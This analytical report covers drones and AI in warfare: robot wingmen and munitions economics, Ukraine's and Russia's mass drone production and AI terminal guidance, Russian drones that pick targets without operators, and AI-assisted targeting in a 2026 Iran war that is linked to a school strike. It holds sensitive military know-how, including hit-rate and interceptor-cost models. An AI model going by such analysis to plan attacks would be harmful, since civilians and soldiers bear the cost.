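The RAND team assumes that software will be able to do a pilot's thinking. Tests already support this for close combat. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held mock dogfights in a simulator between a seasoned F-16 pilot and a computer program. The program kept winning because it manoeuvred faster and more precisely than a person could, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes. In September 2023 DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme flew a modified F-16 under AI control in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California. Safety pilots sat in the AI's aircraft but did not have to take over. Officials did not say which side won.

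In the 2020 simulation, the software was given its opponent's exact position. A real fighter has to work that out from radar returns and camera images while the enemy jams and deceives it. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) a reliable tool for air-to-air combat after DARPA's work, but predicts that real sensors and a wider range of missions will make the problem much harder. It proposes recording crewed F-16 flights so that software can also learn from them. War on the Rocks lists similar obstacles, namely perception, a shortage of training data, and how easily an enemy can fool such systems.

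At 73 Easting and over Nevada, the outcome depended heavily on which side saw the other first. The dogfights tested only what happens after that, once both sides have seen each other, so they are good evidence that software can fly but weaker evidence that it can win an air war. This affects how soon an air force should act on the RAND study's result, but it doesn't contradict the study, which assumes that the AI has become good enough.

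Jamming is another difficulty. If the enemy jams the radio link, a robot is useless unless it can recognise its target and fire without human approval. RUSI expected allowing this to cause political and legal trouble in peacetime. A government that refused to allow it would be buying robots that might stop fighting when jammed.

### Weapons before wingmen

Most ways of adding robot wingmen produce a "less effective force mix" than using the same money and people for more weapons and decoys for crewed jets, according to a RUSI analysis quoted in the Financial Times' *From ‘Top Gun’ to Ghost Bats* (2026). This is the strongest objection to robot fighters, and it counts people as well as money, which the RAND arithmetic does not. Robots still need people to load, launch, repair and guard them.

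Justin Bronk, who studies air power at RUSI, explains the reasoning in *Order Missiles and Bombs to Increase European Combat Air Mass, Not Drones* (2026). European states already have well over a thousand modern combat aircraft. In a war with Russia, they would run out of suitable weapons long before they ran short of aircraft or pilots. Britain's F-35Bs had no weapon with enough range to attack serious ground-based air defences. A purchase of American glide bombs will let each jet carry eight useful weapons on such a mission.

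Norway's order for 580 of these bombs, with training and support, was worth up to $293 million, or about $500,000 a bomb. If a robot fighter costs a third as much as an F-35, the same money would buy about 50 bombs, enough to fill six F-35Bs. If those jets would otherwise have nothing useful to drop, the bombs are clearly the better purchase.

Robots also need air-to-air missiles, which UnHerd prices at $1 million to $2 million each. Suppose a crewed fighter costs $80 million and a robot costs $17 million, close to the RAND ratio, and an air force buys ten missiles for each aircraft at $1.5 million apiece. The fighter then costs $95 million with its missiles, and a robot costs $32 million. Three armed robots cost $96 million, so they have lost their price advantage. They keep it only if the three can share about as many missiles as one fighter gets, but less accurate shooters would normally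 need more.

Bronk also doubts that simpler drones are as cheap as they look. A wave of 500 one-way attack drones can cost over $35 million, as much as a salvo of advanced cruise missiles. Thousands of people must also move, prepare, program and protect the drones before launch. He expects NATO countries to pay much more than Ukraine or Russia for the same thing.

But munitions are also a form of quantity. Bronk wants European air forces to buy many more bombs, missiles and decoys, so he and the RAND team disagree more about what is in short supply than about whether numbers matter. Bronk is also concerned with a war in the next few years, fought with Europe's existing aircraft, while the RAND study describes aircraft and software of the 2030s and 2040s. Once stockpiles are full, more bombs will add little and extra aircraft to carry them will be worth more. An air force that expects to lose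 many of its jets would reach that point sooner.

### The case for a mixed fleet

Air forces are buying robots to fly alongside crewed fighters, not to replace them. In June 2026 the US Air Force awarded production contracts for two models, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, according to Asia Times. It is running a separate competition for the software, so that the software doesn't have to be tied to one maker's aircraft. Britain calls its own effort Storm Fighter, according to Axios' *British robo-wingmen are "very much today's business"* (2026).

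The Belfer Center's *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* makes the usual argument that robots make the pilots they accompany more effective. They can carry sensors and missiles closer to the enemy than a commander would want to send a person. Gunzinger (2024), in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare*, describes a wargame on how a family of such aircraft could make the Air Force more lethal and better able to survive. The game didn't test whether something else would help more, so it doesn't rebut the RUSI analysis.

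A mixed fleet can also be defended as insurance. Lepingwell's correction to the square law, in which strength is average effectiveness times the square of total numbers, gives a rough idea of its value. Take a budget that buys 100 crewed fighters or 471 robots, and suppose that a fighter has nine times a robot's firepower but is no harder to shoot down:

| Fleet | Strength if the robots work | Strength if the robots can't shoot |
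|---|---|---|
| 100 fighters | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| 50 fighters and 235 robots | 195,000 | 128,000 |
| 471 robots | 222,000 | 0 |

A fleet that splits the money between robots and crewed fighters is only about an eighth weaker than an all-robot fleet. If jamming or a software fault stops every robot from firing, the mixed fleet is still stronger than the crewed fighters alone, because the robots draw enemy fire. Such a failure is a serious possibility when every copy of the software has the same weaknesses. The calculation assumes that the enemy spreads its fire evenly and that all aircraft are within range, and both assumptions favour the robots.

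However, an air force that doubts its robots' software and would use them only to draw fire could get the same protection for far less money by buying decoys. It could spend the savings on missiles for its pilots, much as the RUSI analysis recommends. The case for doing this weakens as the robots become more reliable at finding and hitting targets by themselves.

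## Ukraine and Russia: a smaller state fights with mass-produced drones

Robot fighters have not yet been used in a war, but much cheaper robots have been used in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukraine has fewer soldiers and guns than Russia and a far smaller economy. It has tried to make up for this with millions of small drones and, more recently, software that helps them hit their targets, both of which Russia has copied.

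### How many drones each side builds

Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, reports that seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, 900 times as many. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, gives a 2025 total of only 4 million, even though it counts robots of every kind, and forecasts 5 to 6 million for 2026. The 2025 figure is therefore uncertain by at least half a million. Molloy also reports that Ukraine's army used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or over 2.4 million that year. Some of the rest were probably in storage or faulty, and some may never have been made.

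The figure for Russia comes from Ukraine. Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* (2026) reports that Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in May 2026 that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones that year. If both forecasts are right, Russia is building 1.2 to 1.5 drones for every one Ukraine builds. Russia has about four times as many people and an economy more than ten times as large, so the gap in drones is much narrower than the gap in population or economic output. But Russia's output may differ from its plan, and the Ukrainian forecast includes ground and sea robots as well as FPV drones.

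### Casualties and territory

Most estimates attribute the large majority of casualties to drones. Kasapoğlu's *Ukraine's Drone War*, a Hudson Institute report, gives a share for both armies. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine counts only FPV drones in *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026).

| Source | What the figure covers | Drones' share |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and colleagues | Casualties in the front-line kill zone | 75–85% |
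| Molloy | Battlefield casualties that Ukraine inflicts | About 80% |
| Kasapoğlu | Killed and wounded on both sides, 2025 | 70–80% |
| Security council | Russian losses, FPV drones only | 60% |

These shares are probably somewhat too high, because drones film their own hits while gun crews often cannot see where their shells land. A drone may also get the credit for a vehicle that a mine had already stopped.

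Ukraine's General Staff put Russian losses in November 2026 at a record 68,104. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026) notes that the total doesn't separate the killed from the wounded. In the same month the Unmanned Systems Forces, the Ukrainian military's specialist drone branch, counted 20,002 Russian soldiers struck, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). That is 29 percent of the total. If drones caused 80 percent, drone crews in the rest of the army must have hit about 34,500 more. This is possible, since ordinary brigades have drone companies, but the two counts don't prove it.

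Despite the heavy casualties, the front has moved very little. Russia gained ground throughout 2025. In February 2026 Ukraine retook 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) in five days, a gain that Horowitz and colleagues attribute largely to drones. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group that maps the front, found that Russia lost more ground than it took in both September and October. By October the ISW judged that Russian forces had lost the initiative in much of the theatre, Cole (2026) reports in *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*.

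In November, ISW recorded a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026, *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*), while Black Bird Group, which also tracks the war, recorded a net Russian loss of 88 (Костенко, 2026, *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*). Differences this small may depend on how a mapmaker treats ground that a few Russian soldiers have slipped into but do not control. In early December, Ukraine's army chief said Russia had taken about 1,700 square kilometres in 2026, not the 6,500 it claimed (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026*). Even the area Russia claimed is only about 1 percent of Ukraine.

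Russia's ability to replace its soldiers may matter more than territory. Smart and Pfarrer cite an estimate by the economist Janis Kluge that Russia recruited about 29,000 soldiers a month in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, Russia would need more than two months to replace its November losses, although some of the wounded will return to duty. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, thinks it 80 to 95 percent likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has run out of strength.

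### How software completes an attack

FPV crews usually work 10 to 15 kilometres behind the front line and steer using video from the drone's camera. Many attacks fail in the last few hundred metres, because trees and buildings block the radio link as the drone descends, and the drone comes close to any jammer on the target. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so if the pilot is 10 kilometres away and an equally powerful jammer is 200 metres away, the jammer's signal at the drone is 2,500 times as strong as the pilot's. Jamming can also block the video feed, so that the pilot sees only static.

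Terminal guidance removes the need for a link at this stage. As Goldman and Grossman describe it, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the drone is still outside jamming range, then hands over control. The software stores the patch of pixels that shows the target. In each new video frame, it scores how likely each patch is to be the same object and steers towards the best match, until the drone hits or misses.

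Expensive weapons have been able to lock onto a target in a camera image since the 1970s, and now a drone costing about $1,000 can do it too. The American company Auterion, for example, has worked with the Ukrainian firm Vyriy to mass-produce drones with such software. A person still chooses the target. The software only follows a pattern of pixels, so it can lose a tank that drives behind a building or into smoke.

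Ukrainian sources usually put the success rate of FPV drones at 20 to 50 percent, though rates vary widely between units and sectors, according to *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026). Ukrainian special forces needed an average of 10 to 15 drones to disable a Russian vehicle heavily protected by metal screens and soldiers with shotguns. In a 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar put success rates at 10 to 20 percent for manually controlled drones and 70 to 80 percent for drones with autonomous guidance. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, has claimed up to a fourfold improvement from its TFL-1 guidance module.

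The Fourth Law sells the module, and neither its figure nor Bondar's comes from a controlled trial. If the best units received the modules first, some of the improvement would be due to their better pilots. The rates are also a poor guide to the performance of the whole fleet. If a tenth of Ukraine's drones hit their targets 80 percent of the time and the rest 20 percent, the average would be 26 percent.

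### What a higher hit rate is worth

The square law doesn't apply to a weapon that attacks only once, so the calculation for FPV drones is simply

hits = drones launched × hit rate.

Four million drones with a hit rate of 20 percent score 800,000 hits. If software raised the rate to 80 percent, the same drones would score 3.2 million, which would take 16 million drones at the old rate. A cheap module that quadruples the hit rate therefore adds as many hits as quadrupling production.

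Adding a $100 module to each drone also costs far less than building more drones. At $1,200 a drone and a 20 percent hit rate, each hit costs $6,000. If the module raises the hit rate to 80 percent, each hit costs $1,625. The module would pay for itself even if it raised the hit rate only to 22 percent. Building four times as many drones instead would also require pilots to fly about four times as many flights, and Ukraine is short of people.

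The saving in drones is slightly larger for a commander with one important target. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, a crew needs 11 drones at a 20 percent hit rate, or 2 at 80 percent, for at least a 90 percent chance of a hit. The gain shrinks when targets are scarce, because extra hits on a destroyed truck achieve nothing. Stopping a tank may also take several hits, so four times the hits does not always mean four times the losses.

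*Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* uses a similar calculation to compare a €1,000 FPV drone with a €35,000 loitering munition, a professionally made drone that can circle while it looks for a target. The paper assumes that, against a capable enemy with jammers and protected vehicles, an FPV drone disables its target 19 percent of the time and a loitering munition 47 percent. Disabling 450 armoured vehicles would then take about 2,400 FPV drones costing €2.4 million, or 960 loitering munitions costing €33.5 million.

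The success rates are informed guesses, but the conclusion about price would hold even if they were far off. Even a perfect munition could replace only about five FPV drones, yet at €35,000 it costs as much as 35. Any advantage of the better weapon must therefore lie in something other than price. The FPV drones would need about two and a half times as many flights, with pilots and transport to match. Marines on a remote island might not have either, whereas Ukraine fights close to its own workshops and can resupply its crews by road, at least for most of the way.

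### Jammers, cables, nets and interceptors

Neither side has kept a technical lead for long. In 2023 FPV drones mostly used two radio frequencies, 868 and 915 megahertz. Molloy reports that by 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, so an army needed many more jammers to cover the range, and gaps remained along the front. Many pilots also switched to digital video that hops between frequencies. An enemy soldier with a portable receiver could watch the older analogue video and see where the drone was heading.

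Another way to avoid jamming is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam. The pilot can steer all the way to the target, so the cable does the same job as terminal guidance without any AI. However, the spool adds weight, and the cable limits the drone's range and may snag. Ukraine's prime minister said in November 2026 that Russia was using tens of thousands of these drones (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*).

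Some defences work whether a pilot or software guides the drone. Ukrainian troops hang nets along supply roads, and they move at night, in bad weather or under trees, when Russian drones have trouble seeing them. Staying out of sight also weakens AI guidance, because software needs a clear picture as much as a pilot does. These defences spread more slowly than software, which can be loaded onto a million drones at once, but they are cheap and quick to copy.

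Long-range drones are a harder problem for the defender. Kasapoğlu puts the cost of a Shahed at $20,000 to $30,000, an IRIS-T interceptor missile at $450,000 and the most advanced Patriot missile at $3.7 million. Each missile therefore costs 15 to 185 times as much as the drone. Gulf states faced the same problem in 2026. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones, which cost a few thousand dollars each and fly into the attacking drone. If two or three of them can stop a Shahed, the defender spends less than the attacker.

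Russia responded by fitting Shaheds with jet engines, which make them faster and harder to intercept. Myronyshena reports that Russia launched about 530 jet-powered Shaheds in August 2026 and more than 2,730 in September. Ukraine's prime minister expected up to 6,500 in November. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had intercepted about 55 percent of those launched in September. The jet engine improves the drone's quality, but Russia still builds the drone by the thousand.

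### Russia's autonomous drones over Kyiv

In *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war*, Kirichenko (December 2025) argued that Russia had copied Ukraine and overtaken it. Seven months later, in *How Ukraine Put Russia on the Backfoot*, Kofman, Massicot and Evans (2026) discussed how Ukraine's drones had changed the war's momentum. The lead had apparently switched sides within a year, so any assessment of either side's advantage may soon be out of date.

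On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv with 29 jet-powered drones, killing nine people and injuring 47. The drones damaged apartment buildings, the opera house and the German embassy. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, attributed the unusual pattern of the attack to jamming. One set of jammers over the city blocks satellite navigation and another cuts the radio link to the pilot, so the drones used their own cameras and software to find something to hit.

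Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that in 2023 Russia began developing drone systems that do more than lock onto a target a pilot has chosen, and that some designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. They run on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist's computer, or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. Export controls on advanced chips can do little to restrict a computer that anyone can buy, so a larger state that is behind in AI research can still put useful software on its drones.

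The attack is much weaker evidence that the software works well. Jamming did not bring down the drones, but it apparently stopped them from hitting the targets Russia would have chosen. Wandering over the city until the camera recognised a building was a poor substitute for a pilot if Russia wanted to destroy a particular command post or power station, though accuracy hardly mattered if it wanted to frighten people. Kryzhanivska also cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks that Russia is using daylight raids to calibrate its guidance systems and studying civilians' footage to see what the drones hit. If he is right, accuracy should improve, and later raids will be better evidence than this one.

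### Robots in place of soldiers

Russian FPV drones have made it too dangerous for ordinary vehicles near the front to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded or bring up fresh troops. Ukraine increasingly uses small ground robots instead. They completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Defence Ministry data cited in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). The growth is probably real, but units have good reason to record every mission, because each one recorded earns them points to spend on equipment.

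Most of these missions are simple deliveries. They matter because Ukraine can build another robot far more easily than it can replace a driver. Kasapoğlu reports that the General Staff claims ground robots can reduce casualties by up to 30 percent, and that Zelensky has promised to supply 50,000 of them in 2026. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces reportedly captured a Russian position using only aerial and ground robots.

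Capturing a position is easier than holding it, and soldiers still hold the Ukrainian line. A delivery robot usually still needs an operator, although the operator can sit somewhere safer than a truck's cab. So far, robots have reduced the number of people Ukraine exposes to fire more clearly than the number it needs.

### Parts, money and satellites

Ukraine couldn't sustain this effort alone. In the first year of the war, nearly all its drones relied on Chinese parts. Horowitz and colleagues say that the share had fallen to around 38 percent by 2025, as Ukrainian manufacturers took over. Kasapoğlu still describes the industry as deeply reliant on Chinese sensors, motors, battery cells and rare-earth elements. Both can be right if motors assembled in Ukraine still contain Chinese magnets. Even a low share would leave Ukraine dependent on China if its drones couldn't fly without the remaining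 Chinese parts.

Money limits output more than factories do. Ukraine's security council says that the country could make more than 8 million FPV drones a year, well above what it is expected to build in 2026. In June a deputy defence minister said it could make 20 million drones of all kinds if allies paid for them. Officials asking for money may overstate what it would buy. The European Union was then finalising a €90 billion loan, with €6 billion set aside for drones. The €6 billion would pay for 6 million FPV drones at €1,000 each, or about another year's production.

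Larger drones use up such sums much faster. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones on the night of 16 November. Kasapoğlu puts the price of Ukraine's main long-range models at up to $60,000. If the Russian count was correct and all the drones were these models, Ukraine lost up to $80 million worth in one night. Many were probably cheaper decoys, but launching this many drones is expensive even when each one is cheap.

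Ukraine also depends on satellites owned by the American company SpaceX. The company's Starlink network lets pilots on shore steer sea drones hundreds of kilometres away. In December 2026, *Russia lost 68,000 troops in November to seize 20 sq km* (Psaropoulos, 2026) reported that restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments, were hampering Ukraine's air defence. Software that navigates and aims without a link would reduce this dependence, so autonomy may be more valuable to a state that relies on someone else's satellites than to one that has its own.

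### Have drones changed how wars work?

Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, calls the war a new revolution in military affairs. He describes a conflict in which rapid innovation matters more than territorial gains (*The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, 2026). Two earlier works reached the opposite conclusion.

Biddle, in *Back in the Trenches* (2023), compared the war's first eighteen months with the world wars and found surprisingly small differences. Russia had lost at least half of its active tanks, but in 1943 Germany lost more tanks than it had owned at the start of the year. He estimated that Ukrainian artillery caused about eight casualties per hundred shells, against about three in the Second World War, which was a real improvement but in his view a gradual one. Tactics explained the results of attacks better than new weapons did. Attacks on thin defences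 had succeeded, as in Ukraine's Kharkiv offensive of September 2022, and attacks on deep, prepared ones had mostly failed.

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara et al., 2022) examined the use of drones in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. It argued that drones are vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and need support from radars, other weapons and trained staff. On this view, drones continued an old contest between hiding and finding, and did not remove the advantages of stronger militaries.

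Part of Biddle's argument no longer fits the casualty figures. Artillery still caused the most deaths in 2022 and early 2023, but it no longer does. Kasapoğlu reports that FPV drones and drone-dropped munitions accounted for about 40 percent of damaged vehicles in 2024 and 60 to 70 percent by early 2025. Ukraine adopted FPV drones in 2023 because it was short of shells, so part of this rise came from drones doing what artillery would otherwise have done. But Ukrainian drones also stop single trucks 30 kilometres behind the front, which artillery rarely did, and they do so often enough to make some Russian supply roads unusable.

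The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Biddle on tactics. Soldiers on both sides have responded to drones by dispersing, hiding and moving in small groups, which are all methods of his modern system. Kasapoğlu describes Russian teams of two to five men slipping between Ukrainian positions. Deep defences still hold, and in a year when both sides used millions of drones, about as much territory changed hands as a single successful offensive might have taken.

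Calcara and colleagues' argument that drones need support has also held up. Ukraine attacks Russian radars and jammers so that its other drones can fly deeper, much as air forces attack air defences before sending in bombers. But the drones they studied were mostly large, reusable aircraft that cost millions of dollars, and an army might own only a few dozen, so losing one was serious. An army that launches 200,000 small drones a month can lose most of them and carry on, so their conclusion that air defences would contain drones doesn't apply to the weapons that now dominate the front.

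Their claim about stronger militaries fits the land war better than the war at sea. By March 2022 Ukraine had almost no navy left. It has since attacked Russia's navy with missiles, aerial drones, and explosive boats that a small workshop could build. These attacks have destroyed or damaged about 30 percent of the naval forces centred on Russia's Black Sea Fleet, according to Kasapoğlu, and driven the rest from their main base. More artillery could not have done this. But the Black Sea is small, Russia's ships had few ports to retreat to, and foreign satellites guided the boats.

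By early December 2026, neither side had used drones to break through a deep and well-manned defence. On land, such a breakthrough would be the clearest evidence against the sceptics.

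## The Iran war of 2026: cheap drones against costly interceptors

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran from the air. The opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran could not match the American and Israeli air forces, so it fired ballistic missiles and one-way drones at Israel, at American bases and at the Gulf Arab states that host them. In Ukraine both armies rely on cheap drones, but in this war one side had some of the world's most advanced aircraft and interceptors while the other relied mostly on numbers.

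### Thirteen thousand targets in 39 days

According to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, a study of American missile stocks by Mark Cancian and Chris Park, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 39 days before a ceasefire in April. They began with long-range missiles, mainly Tomahawks fired from ships and JASSMs fired from aircraft. Once they had destroyed much of Iran's air defence, their aircraft could fly closer and drop ordinary bombs fitted with guidance kits. Such a bomb costs less than $100,000 and a JASSM $2.6 million, yet both accurately deliver a 1,000-pound payload.

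US forces fired about 2,100 Tomahawks and JASSMs. Even if each one had hit a separate target, other weapons would have hit five-sixths of all targets struck. The coalition's advanced weapons were therefore most useful early on, when they made it safe to use cheap bombs in large numbers.

AI helped to choose the targets. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven, a targeting system made by the American software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). That was three times the campaign's daily average. The figure doesn't separate new targets from those planners had prepared before the war, so it is weak evidence of how much time the software saved.

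One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported.

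Outdated intelligence could have caused this strike without any AI. But software that turns old records into target lists faster also gives people less time to notice that a record is wrong. If 1 percent of targets were mistakes, a force striking 1,000 targets a day would hit ten of them by mistake. The number of targets struck shows how fast a force works, but not whether it chooses targets well.

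### What got through

Iran launched over 500 ballistic missiles and at least 2,000 drones in the war's first four days, by CSIS's count. Coalition defences stopped over 90 percent of Iranian missiles and drones, according to a Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA) study described in Fox News' *More Than 90% of Iranian Missiles Intercepted*. SOFX reported that the United Arab Emirates' (UAE) defences had a 95 percent success rate in the first days.

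Even at such interception rates, many weapons get through if the attack is large enough. Bloomberg counted about 1,200 ballistic missiles and up to 4,000 drones fired at the region in the first weeks, according to Ukrainian News. If defenders stopped 90 percent of them, up to about 520 got through. In July, Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* concluded that these attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases but did not reduce coalition operations.

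In the deadliest strike on US soldiers, a drone killed six of them at an operations centre in Kuwait on 1 March. Army investigators found that nobody had detected it, according to a CBS News story carried in Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). The deaths therefore had nothing to do with a shortage of interceptors. Drones fly low, where radar has trouble detecting them. A Shahed-136 also weighs only about 200 kilograms and takes off from a rail on a pickup truck, so its crew can drive away soon after launching it.

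After a week, Iran was firing 83 percent fewer drones and 90 percent fewer ballistic missiles. The White House told CBS News that missile attacks had fallen because American and Israeli strikes were destroying Iran's ability to launch and build missiles. JINSA described a deliberate change of tactics, from large barrages to small, frequent attacks that kept defenders on alert and gradually used up their interceptors. Both explanations are probably partly right. Ballistic missiles need large launchers that aircraft can find, which may be why missile launches fell further than drone launches.

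### How to calculate a cost-exchange ratio

American and Gulf forces used aircraft and helicopters with guns against drones, as well as air-to-air missiles that cost up to about $1 million each. CSIS found that US forces rarely fired Patriot interceptors at drones, though Gulf states may have done so in the first days. Commentators often point out that a Patriot interceptor, at about $4 million, costs 80 to 200 times as much as a Shahed drone, at $20,000 to $50,000, but this comparison is misleading as a description of the American defence.

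A better measure also counts the damage that the defence fails to prevent:

defender's total cost = cost of interceptors fired + damage from drones that get through.

Suppose that an attacker sends 100 drones at a fuel depot. They cost $35,000 each, or $3.5 million in all, and each one that gets through does $2 million of damage. A Patriot or an air-to-air missile hits 80 percent of the time. The defender can also use interceptor drones that cost $5,000 each and hit half the time. These hit rates and the damage figure are invented, but the missile prices are close to those CSIS gives:

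| Defence | Cost of interceptors | Drones that get through | Damage | Total cost | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 100 | $200m | $200m | 0 |
| Two Patriots per drone | $780m | 4 | $8m | $788m | 223 |
| One air-to-air missile per drone | $103m | 20 | $40m | $143m | 29 |
| Three interceptor drones per drone | $1.5m | 12.5 | $25m | $26.5m | 0.4 |
| Three interceptor drones, then an air-to-air missile at each survivor | $14.4m | 2.5 | $5m | $19.4m | 4.1 |

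Using air-to-air missiles is cheaper than letting the drones through, even at a cost ratio of 29. Patriots generally cost more than the damage they prevent. Two of them cost $7.8 million, so firing them at a drone makes sense only if the drone would otherwise do more than about $8.1 million of damage. Protecting a radar that takes years to replace, or a building full of soldiers, would easily justify the expense.

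A defence with a worse ratio can cost less overall. Adding air-to-air missiles to the interceptor drones makes the ratio ten times worse but saves the defender about $7 million. A planner who tried to minimise the ratio would choose too weak a defence, because a defender who never fires has the lowest ratio of all.

In the table, the defender launches every interceptor without waiting to see whether the previous one hit. If there is time to check after each shot, the defender needs an average of 1.2 Patriots per drone instead of 2, and 1.75 interceptor drones instead of 3. Better tracking software could therefore save interceptors without changing their price. It would help less against ballistic missiles, whose speed leaves little time for a second shot.

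The burden of defence also depends on the two sides' military budgets. Dividing the cost-exchange ratio by the ratio of the defender's budget to the attacker's gives the defender's relative burden. If the defender's budget is 40 times as large, then at a cost-exchange ratio of 4.1, stopping a raid takes about a tenth as large a share of the defender's budget as the raid takes of the attacker's. At a ratio of 223, it takes more than five times the attacker's share. The United States can therefore afford ratios that would ruin a small country defending itself.

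The calculation still omits the cost of radars, crews and flying hours. It also assumes the interceptor drones are already in the right place. Because their range is short, a country with many depots would have to buy a set for each one.

### Running out of missiles

The United States could easily afford the interceptors it fired, but it had no quick way to replace them. Small Wars Journal's *Part 3* (2026) lists CSIS's estimates for the first 39 days:

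| Interceptor | Price | US stock before the war | Used | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot (PAC-3) | $3.9m | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | about 3.5 years |
| THAAD | $15.5m | 360 | 190–290 | about 4.5 years |
| SM-3 | $28.7m | 410 | 130–250 | about 5.5 years |
| SM-6 | $5.3m | 1,160 | 190–370 | about 4.5 years |

Patriot and THAAD interceptors are launched from the ground, and THAAD reaches higher and farther. SM-3 and SM-6 interceptors are launched from ships. At these prices, the interceptors used in the war cost $12 billion to $19 billion in total, or 1 to 2 percent of a year's US defence budget. Park (2026) argues in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* that the problem today is time rather than money.

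The stocks are secret, so CSIS estimates them by adding up deliveries listed in budget documents and subtracting interceptors used in training and past wars. These estimates can change a good deal. By late July CSIS had raised its figure for the pre-war THAAD stock to 452 and estimated that 234 to 278 were left, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. On those figures, the United States had used 38 to 48 percent of the stock, compared with 53 to 81 percent on the April figures. CNN's sources put the share used at nearly 80 percent, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called "NOT TRUE", according to Svan (2026).

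The estimates for Patriot are more consistent. CSIS estimated that 759 to 827 interceptors remained in July, about a third of the pre-war stock. J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026) reports that CSIS's November update gave the same proportion.

A defender that has *S* interceptors and fires *k* at each missile can engage *S*/*k* missiles before running out, whatever either weapon costs. According to Particle.news' *Iranian Barrage Leaves Gulf Air Defenses Near Empty, Reports Say*, the Gulf states held fewer than 2,800 Patriot interceptors before the war, and standard practice is to fire two at each target. That is enough for 1,400 missiles at most, and Iran fired about 1,200 at the region in the first weeks. The Gulf states would have come close to running out if US forces had not fired some of the interceptors used against those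 missiles.

The countries with the smallest stocks were most at risk of running out. JINSA estimated that Bahrain had used up to 87 percent of its Patriots, the UAE and Kuwait about 75 percent and Qatar about 40 percent. The analyst Fabian Hoffmann estimated in To Vima that Bahrain had ordered fewer than 100, so it may have had only a dozen left. JINSA had to estimate both the original stocks and the number fired, and the UAE and Qatar denied that they were running short. But even a wealthy small state with excellent interceptors can't sustain a long defence with only a few hundred of them. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation, thought most Gulf states would have had nothing left without active American support.

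The bombing of Iran also saved interceptors. In the first four days Iran fired about 125 ballistic missiles a day. At that pace, with two interceptors fired at each missile, the US stock of Patriot, THAAD and SM-3 interceptors would have lasted 12 days. After launches fell by 90 percent, the same stock would have lasted about four months. Israel and the Gulf states also fired many interceptors, so the US stock would have lasted longer in either case. Destroying launchers is probably the best way to protect a small stock, although it requires aircraft that can operate over the enemy's territory.

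Production favoured Iran. Early in the war, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran could build 100 missiles a month while the United States could build only "six or seven interceptors", according to Semafor's *Gulf officials insist weapons systems are well stocked amid questions* (2026). Rubio's figure is close to the production rate for THAAD interceptors, 96 a year, but leaves out about 600 Patriot interceptors a year. Together that is about 58 interceptors a month, and firing two at each of 100 missiles would take 200. The planned expansion to 2,000 Patriots and 400 THAADs a year would supply 200 a month, which would be just enough if all of them went to the Middle East and Iran built no faster.

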